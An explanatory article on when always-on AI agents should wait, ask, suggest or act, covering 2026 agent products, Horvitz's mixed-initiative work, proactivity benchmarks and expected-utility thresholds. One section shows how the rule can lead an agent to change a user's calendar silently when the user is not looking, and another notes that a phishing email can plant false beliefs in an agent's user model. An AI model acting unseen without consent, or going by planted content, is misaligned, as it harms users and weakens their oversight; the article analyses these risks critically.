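# When an always-on AI agent should take initiative without being asked

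## What an always-on agent is and what counts as taking initiative

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with software tools, such as searching the web, sending email, editing files or placing an order. Most agents start when a person types a request and stop when the work is finished. An always-on agent keeps its state between periods of work, and it can start working when its user sends a message, when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, or when a timer goes off, such as one set for eight in the morning. When an event or timer starts it, there may be no request to fulfil, so the agent has to decide whether to do anything.

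An agent can harm the user by taking too little initiative or too much. If it stays silent about a deadline it has noticed, the user may miss it. If it speaks too often, people switch it off, and if it acts on a bad guess, it may send a message or make a payment that nobody can reverse. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, describes the underlying question as "who first decides what should be done".

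### Agents on sale in 2026

Several large companies introduced always-on agents to the public in 2026. Meta's launch announcement of September 8, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Once a user shares a goal, Muse draws up a plan and works on it alone, which may include filling out forms and negotiating.

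OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with Dots on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and watches ongoing work to suggest or complete the next step. OpenAI first limited Dots to its more expensive plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people use it.

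Google's Gemini Spark fits the description less well. *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) calls it a task delegation feature, which suggests that much of its work begins with a request. Google renamed it Tasks in November and made it free in the United States (Europa Press, *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'*, 2026). Europeans have waited longer than Americans for all three products. OpenAI attributed its delay to regulatory approvals, while Google gave no reason for Spark's absence, as *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) noted in September. Muse reached the European Union on December 7 (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026).

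| Agent | Who can use it, early December 2026 | Price | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Adults in the US; users in the EU since December 7 | Free; Meta plans to take a cut of transactions | Ortutay; Meta |
| Dots (OpenAI) | ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, since December 2 also in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland; Business Premium and Enterprise customers | Part of paid plans; free trial for Enterprise until January 13, after which Dots are on by default | Ortiz; Keverenge |
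| Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark (Google) | Users in the US; since July, AI Ultra subscribers in most other countries, though not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria at that time | Free in the US; paid plan elsewhere | Europa Press; Sharma |

Besides these three, *Profoundly Proactive*, by the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), includes GrokBot, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Duet and the start-up Instinct, which messages new users from the outset to tell them what it can do. Siegler thinks unprompted contact is what separates these products from Siri and Alexa, because people who can ask for anything often don't know what to ask for, so they ask for nothing.

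Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), a guide for developers, says these agents are arriving now because models are better at judging what users intend and when to check in, and because prices have fallen. To support the price claim, it reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks. The saving on typical workloads was 40%. The claim about judgment matters more for initiative, but it is harder to accept from Anthropic, which sells the models.

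### How an always-on agent runs

An "always-on" agent sleeps most of the time and costs nothing while it sleeps, though to the user it seems to be always running. When an event arrives, a session starts, the model works through the task, and the program saves a record of what happened before the agent goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run, and uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls in which a run takes place. Cloudflare, which hosts software for others, builds on the same pattern. Its *Long-running agents* describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes." Their stored data and schedules survive the sleep, but open connections and anything held only in working memory do not.

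The agent therefore does not watch continuously. It can notice only what is in an event it receives or what it finds when it wakes, so whoever designs the wake-ups also determines its decision opportunities, the moments when it could step in and must choose whether to. For example, an agent that wakes once a day cannot help with a meeting that somebody moved an hour ago.

Anthropic's guide breaks the machinery around the model into five parts.

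Events come from other programs, schedules and finished background jobs. Anthropic recommends putting them in a queue, the **event inbox**, rather than letting each source start the agent directly. Otherwise, two simultaneous events would start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. A small program writes every event to a persistent list, usually a database table, and a separate worker reads the list and starts the agent. The inbox tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates.

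**Timers** wake the agent at a set time or interval. They matter because some good reasons to step in produce no event. For example, no notification arrives when a colleague fails to answer an email.

An always-on agent needs memory because each new session starts blank. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani illustrates this with Anthropic's comparison to engineers who work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. Without stored notes, an agent would offer help on Tuesday that its user turned down on Monday.

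**Permissions.** The developer and the user decide which tools the agent may use and which steps need a person's consent. For example, when Dots start research without being asked, OpenAI limits them to read-only tools.

The **outbox** carries the agent's results to the user. Delivery is a separate step from the work, so a system can complete a run without sending anyone a message.

The agent can be a nuisance even if all five parts work perfectly. They supply occasions, knowledge, limits and a channel, but the model has to judge whether a particular occasion is worth acting on.

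### OpenClaw's periodic check

OpenClaw, a widely known open-source agent, explicitly leaves that judgment to the model. People run it themselves and reach it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some login methods for Anthropic's models), the software sends the model a standing prompt. The prompt instructs the model to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. It ends with "If nothing needs attention, reply HEARTBEAT_OK."

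The software looks for that code word at the start or end of the reply and strips it out. If 300 or fewer characters remain, it discards the message without showing it to the user. If the reply lacks the code word, the software treats it as an alert and sends it to the channel the user has chosen. By default, no outside channel is selected. Users can limit the checks to certain hours of the day.

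How much the model decides for itself depends on the checklist. A user can list specific jobs with their own intervals, such as scanning for urgent unread email every half hour and looking at upcoming meetings every two hours. The software skips the check when no job is due or the checklist file is empty, which saves the cost of running the model. If the file is missing, the check goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

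A single check that includes the full conversation can use around 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text. At 48 checks a day, that comes to nearly five million tokens. OpenClaw offers a cheaper setting that starts each check in a fresh session and uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, but the model must then judge whether anything needs attention without the earlier conversation, which may contain the information it needs.

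### What counts as taking initiative

OpenClaw sends its standing prompt in the form of a user's message, so on paper every check is a reply to an instruction. A useful definition of initiative has to see past that. Tang and colleagues define it relative to the task specification, meaning whatever the current explicit request or a preset rule already calls for. An intervention is proactive, in their terms, when four things hold:

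- The system introduces something of its own that the specification does not entail. This may be an occasion for help, a time to act, a subgoal, an attempt to gather information, or a commitment to some outside action.
- The system had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the specified task.
- It chose on the basis of beliefs about the user's objective, the surroundings and the consequences.
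- Its aim includes a benefit that the user would endorse, or a benefit to a shared task.

A reminder that the user scheduled for three o'clock does not count as initiative. The system starts the exchange, but the user set the trigger in advance and left it nothing to choose. Now suppose a landlord emails to ask for a repair date, and the agent checks the calendar and shows the user a draft reply. This is initiative, because nobody asked for a draft and the agent could have left the email alone. If the user had earlier told the agent to draft a reply to every message from the landlord, the agent would only be following a rule when it wrote the same draft.

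Whether an action counts as initiative depends on prior instructions in real products too. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of a report by the journalist Casey Newton, recounts that Newton's Dot declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. The Dot took initiative only if Newton had not already told it to decline clashing requests.

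Initiative is also separate from autonomy, the degree to which a system works without a person's involvement. An agent that offers a one-line tip nobody asked for is taking initiative. Choosing how to do requested work, such as the wording or the search path, does not count, even if the agent devises the whole plan and works on it for six hours. Initiative does not require long memory either. A warning about an immediate hazard may need none, and a system that searches years of records only on command is still reactive. A clarifying question can count as initiative if the answer would change what the agent does next and no protocol requires it to ask. An alarm that a protocol requires does not count, because the agent has no option to stay silent.

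The definition depends heavily on the word "entail", which is its weakest part. A request for a timer entails one action at a set time. "Look after my inbox" might entail flagging urgent messages, drafting answers, or sending them, and reasonable people will disagree about which. A company could even write a standing instruction so broad that nearly everything its agent did would count as requested. OpenClaw's checklist has a milder version of the same problem. An entry that tells the agent to flag urgent email entails flagging it, and arguably leaves the model to decide only what "urgent" means, but it doesn't entail replying to the sender.

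Requiring that initiative aim to benefit the user raises a different problem, because motives are hard to observe. Meta intends to fund Muse with a share of transactions, so an unrequested shopping suggestion could benefit both the user and the company. Tang and colleagues require only that the aim include the user's benefit, so their definition covers a suggestion with mixed motives but excludes pure advertising, even though the two may look identical to the user. It is simpler to leave motive out of the definition and consider it when judging whether the initiative was good. On this definition, an always-on agent takes initiative when it introduces a goal, question, suggestion or action that no current request or preset rule calls for.

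### The four options: wait, ask, suggest, act

One of OpenAI's demonstrations of Dots, which Keverenge describes, makes a convenient example. The agent notices that its user is working through dinner and checks the calendar. It now has four options:

- It can **wait**, which means staying silent and continuing to observe. Perhaps the user is about to stop.
- It can **ask** whether the user wants something to eat.
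- It can **suggest**, that is, offer something the user is free to refuse.
- It can **act**, changing something outside itself, in this case by ordering the food.

In the demonstration, the Dot suggests two delivery options with prices. After the user picks one, the Dot brings up the details and holds the order until the user approves it. The suggestion counts as taking initiative, but the later steps don't, because the agent is responding to a request once the user has picked a meal.

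Tang and colleagues use nearly the same division (silent, ask, assist, act) and warn against treating the four options as increasing levels of autonomy. A question reduces the agent's uncertainty but takes effort to answer. A suggestion leaves the user in control but still influences the choice, for example by showing two restaurants and leaving out the rest. An action saves the most effort but raises questions about permission and how to undo a mistake. Staying silent lets the agent keep watching and step in later, whereas it cannot take back an interruption.

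Tang and colleagues describe an action as a combination of mode, content and delivery, so suggesting dinner, offering two particular meals and buzzing the phone form a single decision. If the user dislikes both meals, the suggestion may be worth less than silence, even if the agent is certain the user is hungry.

### The dispute of the 1990s

Researchers argued over much of this before language models existed. In the second half of the 1990s, software designers publicly debated whether programs should anticipate their users. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for interface agents, programs that watch what a user does and take over some of the work. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which people operate visible tools themselves, can predict the result and remain responsible for it.

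*Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, 1999) offered a way to treat the two as compatible. Marti Hearst's introduction to the essays describes a flexible arrangement in which person and computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. Her example is AIDE, a data exploration program that makes suggestions and takes direction about what to do next. Mixed-initiative interaction has since become the usual term for a design in which either side may start the next step.

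The arrangement depends on the computer recognizing the appropriate time without direct access to what the user wants. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote his essay about that uncertainty and proposed handling it with probabilities. He also built this approach into LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated whether the user wanted help with the calendar.

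## Estimating whether the user wants help

An agent has to use what it can observe, such as an open email, a pause in typing or a gap in the calendar, to estimate the probability that the user wants a given kind of help. This estimate is called the need probability, p. Each kind of help has its own p, since someone stuck on a spreadsheet formula may want the formula explained but not want a new chart.

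### LookOut's text classifier

LookOut estimated p only for help with the calendar, each time the user opened an email in Outlook. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the method. Horvitz's team used a linear support vector machine, a standard technique for sorting items into two groups. It learns a weight for each feature of a text, such as the presence of a word, and scores a new text by adding up the weights of the features it contains. A phrase like "lunch on Tuesday" might raise the score for scheduling, and "your receipt" might lower it. The team trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not, and it then produced a probability for each new email.

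If p was high, LookOut searched the email for a date and time and filled in an appointment for the user to check. If p was moderate, it asked first, and if p was low, it did nothing.

The classifier could keep learning on the user's own computer. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading an email, LookOut stored that email as an example of one that called for scheduling, so nobody had to label examples by hand. But this method recorded what users did, which doesn't always show whether they would have welcomed help. For example, it would count someone who wrote the appointment on a paper calendar as not wanting help.

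### Lumière and the Office Assistant

An earlier Microsoft project, Lumière, tried the harder task of working out which of about 40 problems an Excel user was having, mostly from mouse and keyboard activity. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) reports that the researchers began by testing whether people could do this. Excel experts in a separate room watched a user's screen and typed advice, which the user believed came from an experimental help system.

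The experts could often identify what users were trying to do, but they were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, users took the bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice they became more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). An agent that learns from its user's behavior could make the same mistake, because its suggestions change what the user does next.

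The studies also showed that the experts relied on clues such as a user searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing a recent action, or taking more steps than necessary. The team built these clues into a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which things make others more likely, with a probability attached to each link.

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a network calculates p. Suppose a user wants help at 100 of 1,000 moments, and has just paused at 60% of those moments and 20% of the others. That makes 60 pauses when the user wants help and 180 when they don't, so after a pause p is 60/240, or 25%. Now suppose the user has also searched through several menus, which happens at half of the moments when they want help and 5% of the others. That leaves 30 of the 60 moments and 9 of the 180, so p rises to 30/39, or 77%, although neither clue is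 convincing alone. (This assumes the two clues are unrelated apart from their link to wanting help.) Lumière's network also allowed for the possibility that an unrelated distraction had caused the pause, which makes a pause weaker evidence that the user wants help.

Evidence also goes out of date. The experts who helped build the model estimated how long each piece of evidence stayed informative and how fast it lost its value after that, sometimes expressing the rate as a half-life measured in user actions.

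Lumière calculated the user's most likely problem and the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. When that probability passed a level the user had set, a small window appeared with advice. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology and closed.

In January 1997, Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière called the Office Assistant, which many people remember as Clippy, after its paper-clip character. It kept the Bayesian approach for interpreting typed questions and covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each Office program. It dropped the lasting profile of the user's skills and the combinations of actions over time, and considered only the most recent events. It also stopped using p to decide when to offer help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project*, an account on his website, that the Office team instead used fairly simple rules to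 bring up the character with tips, and that the researchers feared it would distract people.

The Office Assistant's unrequested tips are poor evidence against estimating whether a user needs help, because the product gave them without making that estimate. But this account comes from Horvitz, whose method the product team chose not to use, and he reports no trial in which the Bayesian version annoyed people less.

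### From screenshots to statements about the user

Lumière's designers had to define every clue by hand and needed a special version of Excel to record them. A language model with vision can read a screenshot of any program. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this continuously. One model transcribes what is on the screen. A second, Llama 3.3 70B, turns the transcript into plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score. A wedding invitation on the screen might yield "is invited to a friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0 and "needs to buy or rent a suit" with 0.4. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them.

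An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to generate possible offers of help, such as a search for cheap suit rentals. It then prompts the model to estimate how likely the user is to find each offer valuable, which gives a p for almost any kind of help without training a separate classifier. Gumbo uses Horvitz's 1999 rule to weigh this estimate together with the benefits and drawbacks of making the offer. Too many offers still got through because the rule is applied to each one separately, although a tenth suggestion in ten minutes is worth less than the first. The team had to add a limit of one suggestion per minute.

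### Two tests of whether models can tell

Asking a language model for p is convenient, but its answer may be inaccurate. Models have been tested on a simpler version of the question with two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases), in which the model either offers help or stays silent.

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced ProactiveBench. They recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and handling everyday tasks, and turned the recordings into short descriptions of events. The test set has 233 real events. The training set has 6,790 events that GPT-4o helped generate in simulated settings.

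To learn which offers users would accept, the team had several models propose tasks and asked three annotators to accept or reject each proposal. The annotators could reject all of them if the events gave no sign that the user needed anything. The team then trained a model on these judgments and used it to grade the benchmark. It agreed with the majority of annotators in about 92% of 120 test cases. Models without this training graded poorly. GPT-4o accepted almost any offer of help, and it never agreed with the annotators in cases where the agent made an offer but the user needed nothing.

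*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels an event as a need for help if the person was using an AI assistant during it. The dataset contains more than 500 hours of screen recordings, mostly from students, divided into 28,528 events, of which 25.3% count as needs. The model being tested receives the preceding five minutes and has to predict whether the person needs help. The team chose negative cases that resemble the positive ones, so a model gets no credit for detecting that nobody is at the keyboard.

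| Model | Benchmark | Needs detected | Offers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ProactiveBench | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProactiveBench | 100% | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | ProactiveBench | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained for the task | ProactiveBench | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ProAgentBench | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProAgentBench | 96% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real recordings | ProAgentBench | 87% | 71% |

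Most of these models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. Nearly all of them offered help far too readily. The trained Qwen2-7B had the best overall score on ProactiveBench, but its results imply that it made an offer at about 98% of the events. Training had improved its offers but had hardly taught it to stay silent. On ProAgentBench, the user needed help in about half of the cases. The scores imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 raised false alarms in about 52% of the other half, and GPT-4o-mini in 86%.

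Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025) suggest in *Overhearing LLM Agents* that developers build many AI agents assuming people will call on them only when they need something. An agent that listens all the time, however, receives long stretches of input that require no action.

The errors that Lu and colleagues describe fit this explanation. When a user opened a code editor and did nothing else, GPT-4o-mini offered a quick-start guide. After a web search for a fading effect in JavaScript, it proposed compiling a list of resources, which was too vague to be useful. GPT-4o made the opposite error when a user setting up a payment system searched for a login tutorial. It offered no help because it judged that the user was making progress.

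Asking models to reason step by step gave mixed results on ProAgentBench. In one case, a person had several browser tabs open, and the model correctly answered that no help was needed when it did not reason step by step. When it did, it offered help based on speculation that the person might have information overload and might want to compare the pages.

Models did even worse at working out what to offer. ProAgentBench has 16 categories of help, and without access to the user's longer history, no untrained model picked the right one more than about 38% of the time. A model that always guessed "information lookup" would probably do about as well, because that category accounts for 35% of all the needs in the data.

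Training on 741 examples of real behavior raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at judging when to help from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62%. One likely reason is that language models don't reproduce the timing of real requests. People turn to AI assistants in bursts with long gaps between them, but a language model deciding at which of the same moments to seek help spread its requests much more evenly.

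Neither label measures whether a person wants an unrequested offer. ProactiveBench relies on annotators, who were computer science students judging other people's activity. ProAgentBench has the same problem as LookOut. It counts people as needing help when they open a chatbot, but they found that help without prompting and might have disliked an interruption a minute earlier. It also counts people who never thought of asking as having no need.

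### Rare needs and false alarms

Even an agent much better than these would make mostly unwanted offers if users rarely needed help. Suppose an agent checks once a minute over an eight-hour day, or 480 times, and the user wants help at 5 of those checks. The agent detects 90% of the needs and raises a false alarm at only 5% of the other 475 checks. On an average day it makes 4.5 wanted offers and about 24 unwanted ones, so only about 16% of its offers are wanted.

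The share of right offers depends on how common needs are as much as on how good the agent is:

| Real needs among 480 opportunities | False-alarm rate | Wanted offers | Unwanted offers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.5 | 24 | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 5 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.5 | 1 | 83% |
| 120 | 5% | 108 | 18 | 86% |

The last row uses roughly the share of events that ProAgentBench counts as needs. At that share, the same agent's offers are right six times out of seven, compared with one in six in the first row, though few people would want 126 offers a day. This is why precision on a benchmark where half the cases are needs cannot predict precision in ordinary use. With DeepSeek-V3.2's rates from ProAgentBench and 5 needs a day, fewer than 2% of offers would be right. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the benchmark's negative cases were deliberately difficult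 and much of a real day is easy to classify, but it shows how far a score of 61% can fall in ordinary use.

The calculation also treats each minute as an independent chance of error. In practice, an agent that misreads a situation at 10:01 will probably misread it the same way at 10:02, and it can avoid repeating the same offer. Lumière did not offer advice again until its ranking of the user's likely problems had changed. Checking less often also reduces the number of unwanted offers. At OpenClaw's default of 48 checks a day, the same error rates would produce about 2. This assumes that all 5 needs were still there when the agent checked, but some would have passed by then.

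Accuracy is a misleading measure here. An agent that never offered help would be correct at 475 of 480 moments, or 99%, while the agent in the first row is correct at 95%. The survey by Tang and colleagues therefore recommends first reporting how common needs are, and counting false interventions per hour. The first row has about three an hour, which a user can judge without any statistics.

### Why the estimate has to be a calibrated probability

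The agent could reduce false alarms by speaking only when the need probability p is high, but p must be calibrated for this to work reliably. This means that p matches how often the user actually wants help. For example, among all the moments when the agent puts p at 30%, the user should want help in about 30%. To check calibration, researchers group the estimates by size and compare the average estimate in each group with how often the user wanted help.

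LookOut's training shows how calibration can fail. Half of its initial training emails called for scheduling. If only one email in ten does so in a real inbox, a classifier trained on the balanced set will overestimate the probability that an email calls for scheduling. Correcting for this difference would lower a rating of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. Learning from the user's own inbox could correct some of the error, as long as the stored examples reflected the real proportions.

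The agent needs a probability rather than a yes or no, because the difference between 31% and 80% affects whether it should wait, ask, suggest or act. When the landlord emails to ask for a repair date, a 31% chance that the user wants help with the reply may be enough to leave a draft where the user will find it, but it is nowhere near enough to send one. A yes-or-no classifier applies the same threshold to both actions, and whoever trains it sets that threshold in advance. The next section works out where the threshold for each action should lie. ProactiveBench and ProAgentBench both score yes-or-no decisions, so their results don't show whether the models' probabilities would be calibrated.

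Developers can prompt a language model for a probability. Shaikh and colleagues had their model rate its confidence from 1 to 10, because earlier research had found such ratings better calibrated than a model's internal next-word probabilities. They tested the ratings with 18 people, after the system had read their last 200 emails. About 76% of its statements about them were correct, including all of those with the highest confidence rating. Where the ratings were inaccurate, they were mostly too low.

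The team summarized this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that could not look up related older statements. That is a large improvement, but always answering 76%, the share of statements that were true, would score 0.18. Those answers would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish true statements from false ones, which an agent also needs to do.

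The test also concerned facts about the user, not whether the user wanted help. An agent may be right that its user has a wedding to attend and still be wrong that the user wants help finding a suit. Good calibration about such facts is some evidence of good calibration about whether the user wants help, but it doesn't establish it.

### What longer memory adds and what it costs

An agent that knows its user's habits should estimate p better than one that sees only the last few minutes, and on ProAgentBench it did. Tang and colleagues tried several ways of giving models a record of past behavior. The best one stored how often people had needed help in each application and what they had needed it for. It raised average accuracy on when to help from 54% to 60%, and on the type of help from 31% to 40%. This record mostly supplied base rates, which a model looking at a single moment lacks. Retrieving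 five similar past events and showing them to the model helped much less, with 55% accuracy on when to help.

Old information can also mislead. A note that the user is debugging a program may be worthless by the evening, while the fact that the user is a doctoral student will hold for years. Shaikh and colleagues have their model estimate how quickly each statement will go stale, and their system gives fading statements less weight when it retrieves information. These estimates serve the same purpose as Lumière's half-lives, but a language model sets them instead of an expert. The model can also get these estimates wrong, and an outdated belief is particularly harmful in an always-on agent, which may keep making offers based on it.

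An agent can also record someone else's interests as the user's. When one participant received a phishing email, the system recorded the email's subject as the participant's own interest, with fairly high confidence. Anyone who can email a user could deliberately try to plant a false belief about what that user wants, and the agent may later act on it.

The same system has a privacy filter that predicts, from the information it already has about the user, what the user would not want it to keep. Participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements (about 4%) as violating their privacy. Some of these came from the phishing email, and others named participants' friends, who had never agreed to be included. At that rate, violations would add up quickly in a system that writes new statements all day.

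Stricter filtering can skew the data. The ProAgentBench researchers blocked sensitive applications such as banking and medical apps, screened the screenshots automatically, and let participants delete anything. They acknowledge that this may have skewed the data towards less private work. An agent trained on such data will learn least about when people want help with their money or health. Starting the agent only on request would reduce what it sees, and Zhu and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which this cut activations to a fifth of the always-active level. But an agent that waits for a request cannot notice needs its user has overlooked. For agents that keep watching, the survey by Tang and colleagues recommends storing each memory with its source, certainty and expiry date, and giving users the right to delete it.

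## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting by expected utility

A friend emails to propose lunch on Tuesday, and an always-on agent estimates a 60% chance that its user wants the lunch entered in the calendar. Whether 60% is enough to act on depends on how much trouble the entry would save, how much harm a wrong one would do, and how annoying a question would be. Horvitz weighed these factors in 1999 with a rule from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Several agent systems published in 2026 use versions of the same rule.

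### The rule for acting or waiting

Suppose first that the agent can only act or wait. The user either wants the help or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigns each one a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, the lunch might look like this:

| | Help wanted | Help unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
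| Wait | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Waiting when the user wants the entry still has a utility of 0.3, because they may add it themselves. Adding an entry the user doesn't want has a utility of only 0.1, because it might lead them to turn down another lunch.

The agent doesn't know which column it is in, so it weights each utility by its probability and adds the results. This gives the expected utility (EU) of each option:

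EU(act) = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p

EU(wait) = p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.7p

Both are straight lines when plotted against p. The line for acting rises from 0.1 to 1.0, and the line for waiting falls from 1.0 to 0.3. They cross where 0.1 + 0.9p = 1 − 0.7p, at p = 0.5625. The agent should wait below this threshold and act above it, so at 60% it should enter the lunch.

The threshold has a simple general form. Let B be the benefit of acting rather than waiting when the user wants help (here 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7), and let C be the cost of acting rather than waiting when they don't (1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9). Then:

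threshold = C / (C + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%.

Two papers apply the same formula to other decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that can answer a question or decline. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares acting with handing the decision to a person. Its threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error, so if an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. In both papers, the probability is the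 chance that the agent's own answer is right, not the chance that a user wants help.

### Adding a question

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but it is also worth less than simply doing what the user wanted. Suppose that asking about the lunch is worth 0.8 if the user wants the entry and 0.7 if they don't:

EU(ask) = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.1p

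This line is nearly flat, because a question turns out about equally well either way. Here are the three options at different values of p:

| p | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.64 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.91 | Act |

The option to ask creates two thresholds. Waiting and asking have equal expected utility when 1 − 0.7p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.375. Asking and acting have equal expected utility when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.75. So the agent should wait below 0.375, ask between 0.375 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. At 60% it should ask, although it should act if it couldn't ask.

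The example gives asking a fixed value, but in practice the value of a question depends on what the agent would do with the answer. A later section covers this.

### What moves the thresholds

The thresholds shift whenever the utilities do. The table changes one circumstance of the lunch example at a time.

| Circumstance | Utilities that change (wanted / unwanted) | Waits below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
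| Original example | None | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| User is in a hurry | Wait 0.1 / 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Action cannot be undone | Act 1.0 / −2 | 0.375 | 0.93 |
| User is concentrating, action is invisible | Ask 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| User is concentrating, action is visible | Ask 0.6 / 0.5, act 0.8 / −0.1 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

A user in a hurry loses more if the agent misses something, so the agent should have a lower threshold for asking. The threshold for acting stays the same because it is where the agent chooses between asking and acting, and the loss from waiting doesn't affect that choice.

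Now suppose that acting means replying to the friend to accept the invitation. Nobody can unsend the email, so an unwanted action is worth −2. (This is outside Horvitz's scale of 0 to 1, but adding 2 to every utility and dividing by 3 would fit them to it without moving any threshold.) The agent should now act only if it is more than about 93% sure that the user wants it to. At 90% it should still ask.

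*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should hand a decision to an expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss caused by asking. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to ask, because even a very uncertain agent gains nothing by asking an expert who would do no better.

Several of Horvitz's twelve design principles are ways to improve the utilities rather than the estimate of p. He recommends limiting the harm from poor guesses, letting users easily dismiss or correct the agent's work, and having the agent do less when it is unsure. When LookOut, his email and calendar program, could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. If similar measures raised the value of an unwanted lunch entry from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent could act when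 p was above 50% instead of 75%.

### How a costly question can lead to action

The result is more troubling when the user is concentrating on a report and any question would break their train of thought. The interruption lowers the value of asking by 0.2, to 0.6 if the user wants the entry and 0.5 if they don't. Asking now beats waiting only when p is above 0.625, and beats acting only when p is below 0.50. No value of p meets both conditions, so the agent never asks. It waits when p is 0.5625 or lower and acts when p is higher.

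A minute earlier, a 60% chance that the user wanted the lunch entered would have led the agent to ask. Now the agent enters it silently, despite the 40% chance that the user doesn't want it.

Horvitz instead expected concentration to raise the threshold for acting, because an unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on something else. This was true of LookOut, which opened windows on the user's screen. If acting disturbs the user as much as asking does, both lose 0.2, and the agent still asks between 0.625 and 0.75 (last row of the table). But an agent that works on its own cloud computer, as OpenAI's Dots do, can change a calendar without the user noticing. Interruption then makes only asking worse, so comparing expected utilities can by itself lead the agent to act instead of ask just when the user is not looking.

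A defender of the rule could answer that the utilities are wrong. A mistake that nobody sees lasts longer, so the agent should count an unwanted background action as worse than a visible one. In the example, asking becomes the best option again for some values of p if an unwanted entry is worth less than about −0.17. This is fair, but it relies on the designer to think of the delayed harm, and mistakes that surface a week later are much harder to notice and measure than interruptions.

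In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair counts as 1 retry, a wrong one counts as 10 more, and a question counts as 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

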